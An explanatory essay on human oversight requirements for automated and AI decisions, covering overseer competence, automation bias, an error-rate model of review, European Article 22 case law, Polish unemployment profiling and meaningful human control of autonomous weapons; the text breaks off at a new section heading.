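# Human oversight requirements in AI governance: their origins and what they assume about human competence

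## What an oversight rule asks of a person

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means that a person monitors an AI system, or reviews its outputs, with the power to override or stop it. For example, an AI tool may analyse a CT scan of a patient's head, highlight suspicious regions and estimate the probability of bleeding inside the skull. A radiologist examines the same scan, compares it with the tool's marks, and either accepts the finding or changes the report. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) use this task in *Keeping an Eye on AI* to illustrate a general framework for oversight. They list a missed bleed, a late diagnosis and unnecessary treatment as possible failures. They define oversight as monitoring and intervening, and call it effective to the extent that it makes harm less likely or less severe.

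Many governments now require human oversight of algorithms. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) collected 41 policy documents that mandate or recommend it for the public sector, and argued that they rest on an "uninterrogated assumption" that people are able to provide it. Green uses "human oversight" only for a person's judgement at the moment when a system produces a particular output, as when a judge decides whether to follow a risk score that recommends releasing a defendant before trial. The overseer might also be a doctor, a caseworker or a software engineer. Green would rather have governments rely instead on institutional oversight, in which an organisation or public body controls whether and how anyone uses the system in the first place.

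Even in the narrow sense, oversight comes in several arrangements, which make quite different demands. Under approval before each decision, nothing happens until the overseer agrees, as with the radiologist and the judge. They see every case, so the strain comes from volume. Under monitoring with power to intervene, the system acts by itself while the overseer watches, as an operator does in a power plant's control room. Doing nothing then counts as consent, and the moment for stepping in can pass. Under review after a complaint, someone who has lost a benefit, for example, asks a caseworker to look at the decision again. The complainant has already found the suspicious case, so the caseworker doesn't have to. But the caseworker never hears from people who don't know that a decision was wrong or who lack the energy to contest it.

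In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) add a kind of control that comes before these. They did fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that tests AI agents, which are systems that turn a goal into a plan and carry it out across files and software. Users can set an agent's task, limits and permissions before it starts, which Passi and Singh call steering.

### The four assumptions

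A rule that puts a person in any of these positions works only if that person notices when an output is wrong, knows a better answer, has the power and time to act, and is disposed to act well. The radiologist has to see the faint bleed that the tool did not mark and recognise that it is not a harmless calcification. She also has to be able to change the report before the patient goes home, and to care more about doing so than about clearing the queue.

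Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, derived a similar list from the purpose of oversight. If the aim is to reduce risk, they reason, the person must have available an action that would avert the risk (causal power), know that the risk exists and which action would avert it (epistemic access), be able to decide on that action and carry it out (self-control), and want to do so (fitting intentions). Epistemic access covers both noticing the error and knowing the better answer. An overseer can do the first without the second, rightly doubting an output but replacing it with something worse.

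Several of Sterz and colleagues' examples concern people who have the formal power to override a system but cannot readily use it. A stop button may not work, or the chance to overrule an output may last only a split second. An overseer who must file a report after every override may let an output stand that she believes is wrong, because she doubts that she could justify changing it. Overseers also need the disposition to act well. Sterz and colleagues imagine a racist who oversees a university's admissions system and deliberately marks down the applicants of colour whom it ranked highly. An override only rejects or changes an output, so whether it helps depends on what the overseer puts in its place.

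Passi and Singh have their own list for agents: knowledge, observation, control and intervention. It doesn't include motives, but it shows how much the ability to act depends on what comes before it. A pause button helps users only if they can tell what the agent has done and when to press it.

All four assumptions have to hold in the same case. If each held 90% of the time and failures were independent, all four would hold only about 66% of the time. Real failures probably cluster, since Sterz and colleagues list exhaustion as a threat to three of their four conditions. Clustering would make the joint figure somewhat higher than 66% on average, but much lower at the end of a long shift.

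### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

Psychologists have studied two opposite ways in which people misjudge automated advice. One is automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated system's output, or to assume nothing is wrong when it gives no alert, despite contrary evidence. In *Automation*, a report to NASA on five experiments, Skitka distinguishes two kinds of error that result. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the automated aid did not flag it. In an error of commission, a person follows the aid's instruction without checking it against other information, or despite information that contradicts it.

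One of the experiments measured both. Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights, steering with a joystick while they watched gauges and a map for 100 events that called for a button press. Half of the students had an aid that announced events and gave instructions. The experimenters had warned them that the aid was fallible and that the gauges were always right. The aid failed to announce six events, and the students who had it missed an average of 2.44 of them, compared with 0.18 among the students without it. On six other events, the aid gave an instruction that the gauges or the map contradicted. Students followed an average of 3.92 of these wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six.

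These students underestimated the aid, guessing that it announced about 81% of events when the true figure was 94%. Their general suspicion of the machine did not lead them to check it in particular cases, which casts doubt on the hope that a warning about automation bias will cure it. They were undergraduates doing a simplified task, not pilots. The aid still helped overall, and students who had it responded correctly to 88.67 of the 100 events, against 83.68 for those without it.

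People also make errors of commission with current AI. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) describes an arrangement that passes questions to people when a model has low confidence in its answers. The model was wrong on 76 of the 122 such questions in the test. When participants saw the model's two leading answers, their accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points on the questions the model had right. On those it had wrong, accuracy rose by 5.3 points, too small a gain to distinguish from chance. Although the arrangement relied on human judgement for these questions, people who saw the model's outputs adopted its wrong answers more often than not.

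Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject automated advice even when it is more accurate than one's own judgement. Sterz and colleagues trace it to too little trust in the system or too much confidence in oneself, and note that it leads people to override outputs that were accurate and fair. A much older anecdote points the same way. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present on the night shift, because otherwise the operators switched the process to manual. (She took this as a sign of how much people value their own skill, so it may not be distrust of the machine as such.)

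The same overseer can approve wrong outputs and reject some correct ones, so the two tendencies do not cancel out. Advice to be more sceptical may reduce the first kind of mistake but increase the second.

### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote about process plants and flight decks, where engineers had given routine control to computers and left a human operator responsible for whatever went wrong. Her argument begins from a contradiction in that job. The company installs the automatic system because it does the work better than the operator, then tells the operator to make sure it is working properly.

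If engineers can specify a decision fully, the computer makes it faster than a person could, takes more factors into account and applies the criteria more exactly. The operator therefore cannot check in real time that the computer is following its rules, and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. But if the company brought in the computer because human judgement was not good enough for this decision, the operator has no clear basis for judging the result, which is why Bainbridge concluded that the human monitor has "an impossible task".

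Staying attentive is also difficult. Drawing on vigilance experiments dating back to 1950, Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An alarm can monitor the display instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Some plants made operators write a log to keep them alert, but she observed that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

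Meanwhile, the operator's hand skills and knowledge of how the plant behaves fade without use. Classroom teaching does not replace that knowledge, because people acquire it by acting and seeing what follows. Losing a skill because a system now does the task is called deskilling. Yet operators take over when something is already wrong and the work calls for more skill than usual. Bainbridge also noted a concern that automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would never have. She suggested a period of hands-on control in every shift or, failing that, practice on simulators. Her last irony was that the most successful systems, which hardly ever need a person, may therefore require the most spending on training.

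How far Bainbridge's argument applies to someone reviewing an AI system's output depends on the task. The contradiction is strongest when the overseer has only the information the system had. It is weaker when the overseer has other information (a radiologist may know that the patient fell off a ladder that morning) or when checking an answer is easier than producing one. Deskilling depends on how many cases the overseer still decides unaided. The argument is best taken as a reason to expect problems, but their size has to be measured.

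Jones (2015), in *The Ironies of Automation Law*, extended the argument from engineers to lawmakers. In five case studies, Jones found that policymakers responded to problems involving automation by simply adding a person to the process or removing one. The value they had meant to protect ended up more vulnerable than before, or their goal became harder to achieve.

### When review lowers the error rate

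A little algebra shows how good an overseer has to be. Suppose a system decides between two options, such as bleed or no bleed, and is wrong in a fraction *e* of cases. The overseer overrides wrong outputs with probability *d* and right outputs with probability *f*. Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as a signal detection task, in which a person gathers evidence until there is enough to justify stepping in. In those terms, *d* is the overseer's hit rate and *f* is the false alarm rate.

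Errors that remain after review come from two places. Of the wrong outputs, the overseer lets a share 1 − *d* through, which leaves *e*(1 − *d*). Of the right outputs, the overseer spoils a share *f*, which adds (1 − *e*)*f*. The error rate after review is therefore

*e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)*f*.

Review helps only if this is smaller than *e*. Subtracting *e* from both sides leaves the condition (1 − *e*)*f* < *ed*, and so, for any overseer who makes some false alarms,

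*d*/*f* > (1 − *e*)/*e*.

The left side describes the overseer and the right side the system. An overseer who catches half of the wrong outputs and overrides one in ten of the right ones has *d* = 0.5, *f* = 0.1 and a ratio of 5. The table gives the result for 1,000 cases.

| System's error rate | Errors before review | Errors caught | Right outputs spoiled | Errors after review | Break-even *d*/*f* |
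|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 400 | 200 | 60 | 260 (26%) | 1.5 |
| 10% | 100 | 50 | 90 | 140 (14%) | 9 |
| 1% | 10 | 5 | 99 | 104 (10.4%) | 99 |

The same person, working equally well in both cases, removes more than a third of a poor system's errors but makes a very good system's errors ten times as common. This overseer reduces errors only when the system is wrong more than one time in six. At an error rate of 1%, someone who catches half of the errors helps only if they wrongly change fewer than about one in 200 correct outputs.

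In other words, review lowers the error rate exactly when more than half of the overrides are corrections. An organisation can check this from a sample of its own overrides without knowing *e*, *d* or *f*, if it can later establish the right answers.

The formula also suggests why reviewing decisions after a complaint can work when requiring approval of every decision fails. The result depends on the error rate among the cases the overseer sees. If a system errs in 1% of all cases but in 40% of contested cases, the overseer in the table would make outcomes worse by reviewing every case but improve them by reviewing only the contested ones.

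Skitka's averages allow a rough test on real behaviour. If the aid had controlled the response buttons directly, it would have been wrong on 12 of the 100 events, six in which it gave no prompt and six in which it gave a wrong instruction. The students got 5.64 of those 12 right, so *d* was about 0.47. They failed on 4.97 of the 88 events that the aid had right, so *f* was about 0.06. Their ratio was therefore about 8.3, against a break-even value of 7.3, and the errors fell from 12 to 11.33. This is nominally complementarity, in which a person and a system together do better than either alone. But the margin is only two-thirds of one event in a hundred, and *f* here includes slips and slow reactions as well as deliberate overrides.

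The model leaves out a lot, including reasons for review other than accuracy. With only two options, anyone who rejects a wrong answer chooses the right one, so the assumption that the overseer knows a better answer is automatically met. With more options, *d* should count only the overrides that reach the right answer, which will make it lower.

It also treats all errors as equally harmful. Suppose a system error that the overseer misses does twenty times as much harm as an error the overseer introduces, as might happen if the system misses bleeds and the overseer orders needless repeat scans. At an error rate of 1%, the break-even ratio then drops from 99 to just under 5, and the overseer in the table is barely worth having.

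The assumption that *d* and *f* stay fixed is harder to defend, because people behave differently when the thing they are looking for is rare. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analysed experiments in which students classified images of white blood cells as cancerous or non-cancerous. No AI was involved, but searching for a rare cancerous cell resembles searching for a rare wrong output. As the cancerous cells became rarer, students missed a larger share of them and raised fewer false alarms. When one image in ten showed a cancerous cell, they missed 51.1% of the cancerous cells. Taking a majority vote among seven students raised the miss rate, because each student was more likely than not to miss a cancerous cell.

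If overseers of AI behave similarly, both *d* and *f* fall as the system improves. The last row of the table then overstates the damage, because overseers would not keep overriding a tenth of the outputs of a system that is nearly always right. But they would also catch fewer of the remaining errors. Passi and Singh likewise observe that a highly reliable agent can be harder to oversee than an unreliable one, because its user grows complacent. Financial incentives can offset some of this, but according to Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, the business professors Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon found that the pay needed to keep people checking consistently rises sharply as the AI becomes more reliable.

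## The European rule against decisions made by machine alone

European law restricts solely automated decisions, which are decisions made about a person with no human involvement or only token involvement. An example is a loan refusal made by a bank's software when nobody at the bank looks at the application. France adopted an early version of the rule in 1978, in Article 2 of its data protection act. The European Union's *Directive 95/46/EC* (1995), known as the Data Protection Directive, then required every member state to put a similar rule into its own law. The current version is *Article 22. Automated individual decision-making, including profiling* of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied directly in all member states since May 2018.

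| Law | Decisions it restricts | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| French act of 1978, Article 2 | Court decisions that assess someone's behaviour on the basis of an automated profile; administrative and private decisions that do so on that basis alone | None in the article |
| 1995 Directive, Article 15 | Decisions with legal or significant effects, based solely on automated processing that evaluates personal aspects such as creditworthiness or performance at work | The decision belongs to making or performing a contract, and the person either got what they asked for or has suitable safeguards; or a law with safeguards authorises it |
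| GDPR, Article 22 | Decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, based solely on automated processing of any kind | The decision is necessary for a contract; a law with safeguards authorises it; or the person has explicitly consented |

### The French act and the argument from dignity

The French act became law on 6 January 1978 and took full effect two years later, according to the *1er rapport annuel 1978 1980* (1980) of CNIL, the data protection authority that the act created. Under Article 1, as worded in the Sénat's *Projet de loi relatif à l'informatique, aux fichiers et aux libertés* (1977), computing must serve every citizen and must not harm human identity, human rights, private life or liberty.

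Article 2 treats courts more strictly than everyone else. A court may not base a decision that assesses someone's behaviour on an automated profile of their personality, even if a judge also considers other evidence. An official or a company may use such a profile as long as it is not the only basis for the decision, so a human decision-maker makes its use acceptable outside the courts. The European rule adopted only the more permissive provision, but France kept both. When French deputies revised the country's data protection law in 2018, they adopted Forteza's (2018) *Amendement N° CL104*, which makes the same division between court decisions and all others.

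Article 3 gave people a separate right to know and contest the information and reasoning behind an automated result used against them. This helps someone who suspects a mistake to show where it is.

Neither article mentions accuracy. Jones (2017), in *The right to a human in the loop*, traced the European rule to a concern for the dignity of the person whose data the computer processes. On this view, a person is wronged when a machine alone judges their character, even if the judgment is correct. Jones found that law in the United States instead encouraged full automation as a way to make decisions fair and objective. Adding an official to the process makes little sense if the concern is that officials are prejudiced or arbitrary.

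Jones raised an objection of this kind in the earlier article on the ironies of automation law. A computer that applies the same criteria to everybody can have an equalising effect. If some people can bypass it and reach a human decision-maker, officials can again favour those who have historically been favoured. Jones also doubted that the European right had done much to reduce bias and error, since both people and machines produce them.

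American law has been inconsistent in its trust of machines, however. In cases on police searches, courts have tended to see a machine as less intrusive than a person. In *United States v. Karo* (1984), for example, the Supreme Court held that agents invaded a man's privacy only when they monitored the signal from a tracking beacon hidden in a container, not when he accepted the container. For telemarketing, Congress and the regulators did the opposite and restricted automated calls more tightly than human ones. One judge explained that a human caller would realise that a phone number had changed hands, while an automatic dialler would keep calling. In *A Right to a Human Decision*, Huq (2020) saw American law moving towards the European idea, especially in criminal justice.

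### What the European Commission feared in 1992

The European Commission first proposed a data protection directive in 1990. The proposal's rule on automated decisions was almost a translation of the second half of the French Article 2. It covered administrative and private decisions that assessed a person's conduct based solely on an automated profile.

In 1992 the Commission amended the proposal and explained why the rule was needed. It wrote that as software became more sophisticated, the machine's result would have "an apparently objective and incontrovertible character". It warned that a human decision-maker might give that result too much weight and so abdicate responsibility. This describes automation bias, so the worry about human deference dates from the drafting of the Directive.

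It also complicates Green's charge that oversight policies rest on an unexamined assumption about what people can do. The Commission had seen the problem thirty years earlier, but it responded by requiring human judgement, even though it said it feared that people would fail to exercise any.

The Commission interpreted the word "solely" broadly, so that the rule also barred people from strictly applying a system's results. On that reading, an official who simply copies out the computer's answer breaks the rule, even though a human being has taken part. The Commission gave the example of an employer who rejects a job-seeker only because of a computerised psychological test. Its explanation also called for more human judgement where an automated decision would put the individual in greater danger. The final article kept the word "solely" but included neither the ban on strict application nor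 the call for more judgement in riskier cases. It did not specify how much a person must do.

Two other parts of the explanation bear on what came later. One concerned lending. The Commission accepted that software could approve loans by itself, but if the score pointed to a refusal, the bank might have to postpone its answer until someone had studied the case. This would spare staff from reviewing every application and direct their effort to the people whom a mistake would hurt. (It would do nothing about loans that the software wrongly approved, which can also hurt a borrower.)

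The European Parliament wanted to allow automated decisions whenever the person consented to them. The Commission rejected this, reasoning that a job-seeker who needs the job is in no position to say no. It accepted an exception for contracts, but only if the safeguards included a chance for people to defend their point of view. The 1995 Directive weakened this requirement by listing such a chance only as an example of a suitable safeguard.

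### What the GDPR changed

Article 22 covers more decisions than the 1995 rule it replaced, which applied only when the processing evaluated aspects of someone's personality or behaviour. Article 22 applies to any automated processing with a sufficiently serious effect. It also gives people whose cases fall under the contract or consent exceptions a right to obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. *The Right Not to be Subject to Automated Decisions Based on Profiling*, a chapter comparing the two articles, concludes that the protection is stronger on its face but raises doubts about it. An obvious weakness is that explicit consent, which the Commission had rejected in 1992, is now an exception.

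Under Article 22, an organisation can involve a person before or after a decision. If it involves someone beforehand, the decision is not solely automated and the article does not apply. The organisation can instead rely on an exception, let the machine decide, and make a person available afterwards to anyone who objects.

During the negotiations, a committee of the European Parliament tried to strengthen the requirement for human involvement. Jones records that the committee replaced the right to "human intervention" with a right to "human assessment". Its draft would also have restricted decisions based predominantly, not just solely, on automated processing. The final regulation went back to "intervention" and "solely".

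Other governments, including several outside Europe, chose the same approach. Of the 41 policies that Green collected, 20 restrict solely automated decisions, and all 20 are laws or proposed laws. Green ranks such restrictions as the least stringent of the three approaches to oversight in the collection.

### How much human involvement is enough

The rule's weakness is that it covers only solely automated decisions. Suppose a bank's software rejects 500 loan applications overnight, and in the morning an employee selects them all and clicks "confirm". If that click is enough to make the refusals no longer solely automated, the bank has escaped Article 22. The applicants may even be worse off than under one of the article's exceptions, because they lose the right to human intervention and the bank can say that a person decided. Green describes human oversight policies in general as a regulatory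 loophole that lets agencies adopt faulty algorithms and shift the blame to the staff who operate them.

Huq observed in 2020 that no jurisdiction had precisely defined the right to a human decision. European regulators had begun to define it, however. In guidelines finalised in February 2018, the Union's data protection authorities wrote that an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. If an employee routinely applies automated profiles without actually influencing the result, the decision still counts as solely automated. Meaningful human involvement requires more than a "token gesture". The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

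These conditions match some of the four assumptions behind oversight. Authority is part of the power to act, a reviewer needs competence to know a better answer, and access to all the data gives the reviewer a chance of noticing an error. The guidelines are less specific about time, so an employee with full authority and good training but only forty seconds per file could meet the conditions and still approve nearly everything. The guidelines also do not establish whether a competent person can detect the particular system's errors.

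A dispute over Uber drivers tested the standard in court. Uber had accused drivers in Britain and Portugal of fraud and ended their work for the company by cutting off their access to its app. Its software had detected suspicious patterns, but Uber said employees had investigated before anyone lost access. In 2021 a district court in Amsterdam, where Uber has its European base, accepted this. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal reversed the finding in April 2023, holding that Uber had not shown that the human involvement was much more than symbolic. Among other things, Uber had not spoken with the drivers before deciding and had not made clear what qualifications and knowledge its reviewers had.

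Both courts considered the same review process but differed in how much evidence they wanted from the company. The appeal ruling pressures organisations to document who reviews a decision, what they look at and whether they hear from the person affected. Such records can prove that a review took place, but they are weaker evidence that the reviewer would have caught a mistake.

In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates scores predicting whether people will repay their debts. After a lender refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA for information about her score. SCHUFA disclosed the score and explained in general terms how it worked, but kept the weight of each factor secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that the lender made the decision.

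The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if a third party "draws strongly" on it when choosing whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract with the person. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a consumer loan to someone with a low score. The Court of Justice reasoned that a narrower reading would leave a gap. The agency would be outside Article 22 because it had not refused the loan, and the bank that had refused it could not explain how the score was calculated.

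After this ruling, a human signature on the final decision does not necessarily exempt the score from the rule. What matters is how much the score influences the outcome, which is closer to the Commission's concern in 1992. But the Court did not set a threshold. It is also unclear how the test would apply to a careful loan officer who follows a very accurate score in 97% of cases because she agrees with it, since the outcomes alone would not distinguish her from a colleague who never opens the file.

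In February 2025, in a case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the same Court held that people can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles the company actually applied to their data. This strengthened the position of people who want to challenge a result. Article 3 of the French act had contained a similar right in 1978.

### Britain loosens the rule

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR in its domestic law after leaving the European Union. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 then replaced Article 22 with four new articles, 22A to 22D, which took effect in February 2026.

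The statute now defines a solely automated decision as one with no meaningful human involvement. This is stricter than the word "solely" alone and adopts the standard from the 2018 guidelines. Anyone assessing whether human involvement was meaningful must consider how far the decision was reached through profiling. Ministers can make regulations specifying what does or does not count as meaningful involvement.

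The Act also permits many more automated decisions. The old restrictions largely remain for decisions that use especially sensitive information, such as data about health or ethnic origin. Most other significant decisions no longer have to fall under one of the three exceptions. An organisation may automate them if it tells people about the decision and enables them to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

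Britain has thus moved much of its human oversight from before the decision to after a complaint. This is defensible if the alternative is an employee confirming hundreds of decisions with no time to examine them. A reviewer who hears from the applicant may learn something missing from the system's data, such as that a debt on the file belongs to somebody with the same name. But such an error may go uncorrected if the applicant never complains.

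In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a smaller change to Article 22 as part of a package of amendments to the Union's digital laws. The new wording would replace the right not to be subject to automated decisions with a list of conditions under which organisations may make them. The three exceptions would stay, but an organisation could rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision, which removes an argument that automation is not "necessary" in such cases. The amendments will become law only if the European Parliament and the member states' governments agree to them. The proposal does not define how much a person must contribute before a decision stops being solely automated.

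### Profiling the unemployed in Poland

All these versions of the rule assume that a person's involvement changes the decision, or at least could. A Polish programme shows how small the change can be. In 2014 Poland's public job centres began sorting unemployed people into three profiles. A clerk interviewed each person and entered the answers, and a computer calculated the profile, which determined what help the person could get. People in the third profile, whom the system judged furthest from finding work, had access to very little of the support available to those in the second.

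The clerk could change the profile, so the decision was not formally the computer's alone. In *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (2015), written for the Panoptykon Foundation, a digital rights group in Warsaw, Niklas, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Szymielewicz reported that clerks changed the profile in 0.58% of cases. Observers of the programme attributed this to lack of time, fear of trouble with supervisors and a belief that the computer was objective. Lack of time limits a clerk's power to act, and fear of supervisors affects the disposition to act well. Belief in the computer's objectivity is the excessive weight that the Commission had described in 1992.

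Clerks changed about six profiles per 1,000 people. Even if every change corrected a mistake, their review lowered the error rate by at most about 0.6 percentage points. If the computer put 100 of the 1,000 people in the wrong profile, the clerks left at least 94 of them there.

A low rate of changes does not by itself prove that the clerks were deferring to the computer, because nobody knows how often the computer was wrong. If it misplaced only six people in 1,000, the clerks might have caught every error. That would be remarkable accuracy for a profile based on a single interview, but the number of changes cannot rule it out. Clerks also had some influence earlier in the process, because they recorded the answers the computer used.

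Poland abandoned the programme in 2019, after its Constitutional Tribunal ruled against part of the legal basis. The Tribunal objected that a ministerial regulation rather than an act of parliament specified which personal data the job centres could collect for profiling. It did not base its ruling on the clerks' failure to change the results.

If the clerks had changed the computer's choice of profile more often, it would have been easier to argue that their involvement was meaningful, and a rule like Article 22 would have been less likely to apply. But more changes would not have shown that the clerks were improving the decisions, since a clerk who distrusted the computer might mostly have moved people out of the right profile.

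## Human control over weapons

The requirement for human oversight has a second origin, in arguments about weapons that choose their own targets. Once a person activates an autonomous weapon, it selects and attacks targets without anyone approving the strike. According to News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026), the person who activated it may not know exactly what it will hit, or when or where. Some of these weapons use no AI. Ships, for example, have long carried guns that fire automatically at incoming missiles.

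In March 2013 a British minister told the House of Lords that weapons would "always be under human control". Article 36, a British campaign group, replied in *Killer Robots* (2013) that this promise could mean very little, because somebody always sets some limits on a weapon's mission, and so even a fully autonomous weapon is under human control in a weak sense. The Ministry of Defence had written in 2011 that it would be "only a small technical step" from a drone that reports targets to a supervisor to one that fires based on its own sensors. The ministry thought such an attack could be legal if the system assessed the rules of war properly.

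Article 36 asked the government to commit instead to "meaningful human control over individual attacks", and listed three requirements. The people planning and launching an attack need enough information about the target area, why a target was suggested and the likely effects. A person must take a positive action to start the attack. Those who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome. In a later briefing, Article 36 (2015) added that control requires more than pressing a button when a computer prompts it. Three years later, European data protection authorities made a similar demand of bank employees, ruling out token gestures.

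The words "over individual attacks" make the standard much stricter. Suppose an operator launches a drone that circles for a day and strikes six vehicles in different places. If each strike requires a separate assessment of the target and its surroundings, launching the drone does not give the operator meaningful control over all six strikes. But UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, observed that people began using the phrase without those words. It could then refer to control over the weapon as a whole, over its critical functions or over each attack.

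### The American wording

The US Defense Department had adopted its own standard a few months earlier, in November 2012. Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons, requires designers to make sure that the people who command and operate a weapon can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" to the use of force.

This is a requirement for the design of a weapon, whereas Article 36's standard applies to each attack. Judgment can also come much earlier than control. A ship's captain may judge that the threat of missiles justifies switching on an automatic gun for the night, and the gun can then fire without further human approval. Whether that is an appropriate level of judgment depends on the circumstances. The legal scholar Crootof (2016) notes in *A Meaningful Floor for "Meaningful Human Control"* that Article 36 preferred "meaningful" partly because it is a general standard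 that does not vary with context in this way.

The Department of Defense's revised directive (2023) relies heavily on preparation before combat. It calls for rigorous testing in realistic conditions, and for training and procedures suited to each system. ASDNews' *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023) quotes a defence official calling the revision "a clarification, not a major change". The revision kept the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", and both Human Rights Watch (2023) and the Arms Control Association criticised the department for leaving it undefined.

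### Why people want human control

One reason is the law of war, which requires an attacker to distinguish civilians from lawful targets, avoid civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the expected military advantage, and take feasible precautions to reduce civilian harm. Article 36 argued that no calculation can settle how much harm is excessive. It said the rules require a moral decision by someone who is free to break them, and that handing this decision to a machine would change the nature of the law. This argument would still apply if the machine were always right, as would the French concern for dignity in 1978.

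Crootof accepts that human control often helps people obey these rules, but thinks the rules should take priority. A precision-guided missile may kill fewer civilians than a bomber with a pilot on board. A definition of human control that ruled out the missile would then increase the harm the law is meant to limit.

Another reason to require human control is to hold someone responsible for killing. Human Rights Watch argued in *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control*, a 2016 memorandum that Crootof quotes, that the requirement would make it possible to hold someone legally liable. Crootof doubts this because international criminal law punishes wilful acts. If a careful operator launched a well-tested weapon that did something unexpected and terrible, investigators could identify the operator, but the operator would have committed no crime. Crootof proposes making states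 pay compensation.

Militaries also have practical reasons to want human control. Commanders want weapons that hit the intended targets and spare their own side, and the Department of Defense requires evidence of reliability under realistic conditions as well as compliance with the law of war. But military effectiveness can favour less human control. Some defensive weapons are useful because they can respond before a person knows about the threat. If someone had to deliberate over each incoming missile, the soldiers the weapon protects might die.

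### Agreement without a definition

By 2016 many governments supported meaningful human control, but they did not agree on what it meant. Crootof imagines three states that all endorse it. One requires a person to approve every action, another requires only that a person can watch and veto, and the third counts the original programming as sufficient control. All three could vote for the same wording, though the third would permit the weapons that campaigners wanted to ban.

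Crootof suggests that this vagueness may be a strength. Governments can often agree on a broad principle, such as a right to life, while disagreeing about abortion or the death penalty. The law of war already bans weapons that are "by nature indiscriminate", which rules out extreme cases but leaves others open to dispute. For example, campaigners thought this ban covered anti-personnel landmines, while the United States maintained that mines which deactivate themselves could be lawful.

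Several groups tried to make the idea more precise. Crootof compares four of their proposals:

| Proposal | What people must know | What people must be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| International Committee for Robot Arms Control | The full situation in the target area, including changes since they planned the attack | Deliberate about the target and quickly suspend or abort the attack |
| Center for a New American Security | Enough to ensure that the attack is lawful | Make a conscious decision, with proper training and a tested weapon |
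| Article 36 | The aim, the technology and the context | Judge and act in time, with a chance to intervene |
| International Committee of the Red Cross | No separate requirement, but strict limits on the weapon's tasks, targets, area and duration | Oversee the weapon and deactivate it if necessary |

These lists cover much of what an overseer needs to notice an error and act on it. They are less explicit about motives, although Article 36 also asks for accountability, which gives people a reason to take care. The robot arms control committee's version is the most demanding, and perhaps impossible to meet. Horowitz and Scharre, who wrote the Center's version, objected that people have attacked without a perfect view of the target since at least the invention of the catapult, and that nobody can call back a thrown rock. (Scharre had led the group that drafted the 2012 directive.)

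### The Patriot shootdowns

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American crews operating Patriot air-defence missiles shot down two allied aircraft. The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March, and both men on board died. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) gives the findings of the Royal Air Force inquiry, which had witness statements from both countries and the aircraft's data recorder.

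The Patriot crew were watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol appeared on their radar indicating that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar equipment, was coming directly at them. Their equipment sent a signal that friendly aircraft are supposed to answer automatically, but received no reply. They had about one minute to decide. Their rules allowed them to fire in self-defence, and they did.

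The computer had misclassified the Tornado because the computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, rather than only those Iraq was known to have, and the Tornado's descent towards its base matched them. The Tornado's identification system had a fault, probably a loss of power, that its crew did not know about. The battery also lacked the codes for a second identification system that all coalition aircraft used.

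The Patriot crew had little other information. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The inquiry thought a fuller picture of the airspace would have made them more likely to recognise the Tornado as friendly.

The Patriot crew that shot down a British Tornado in 2003 was fully trained, but the training had taught them to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. It focused on recognising generic threats rather than false alarms. If the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

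The assumption that an overseer notices errors failed most clearly. The crew checked for a reply, but this added little because the computer had already used the missing reply as one of its signs of a hostile missile. They had the power to hold fire, which was the better choice, but they had very little time and no good way to know it was better. If the symbol had been correct, waiting might have killed them.

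The findings do not suggest that the soldiers were careless or meant harm. They followed their rules, and the army had trained them to trust the computer. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) argue in *What is Human in Judgment?* that if an organisation instructs soldiers in its procedures to trust a system more than its accuracy warrants, the organisation is at fault, and the error is not simply an individual's automation bias.

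This attack would satisfy a rule that only required a person to approve each launch, but not Article 36's standard, because the crew lacked adequate information about what they were shooting at. More testing against friendly aircraft and practice with false alarms, the kind of preparation Directive 3000.09 later required, might also have helped.

On 2 April, Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18C returning to its carrier, killing the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White (The Register, 2004). The British inquiry did not examine that case. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) attribute both accidents partly to failures in the Patriot's automated tracking and identification, and partly to an organisational habit of defaulting to the automated settings.

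Crews can also mistakenly reject correct information from a system. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected this and relied on their own mistaken judgment.

### Reliance on AI in an aircraft-identification experiment

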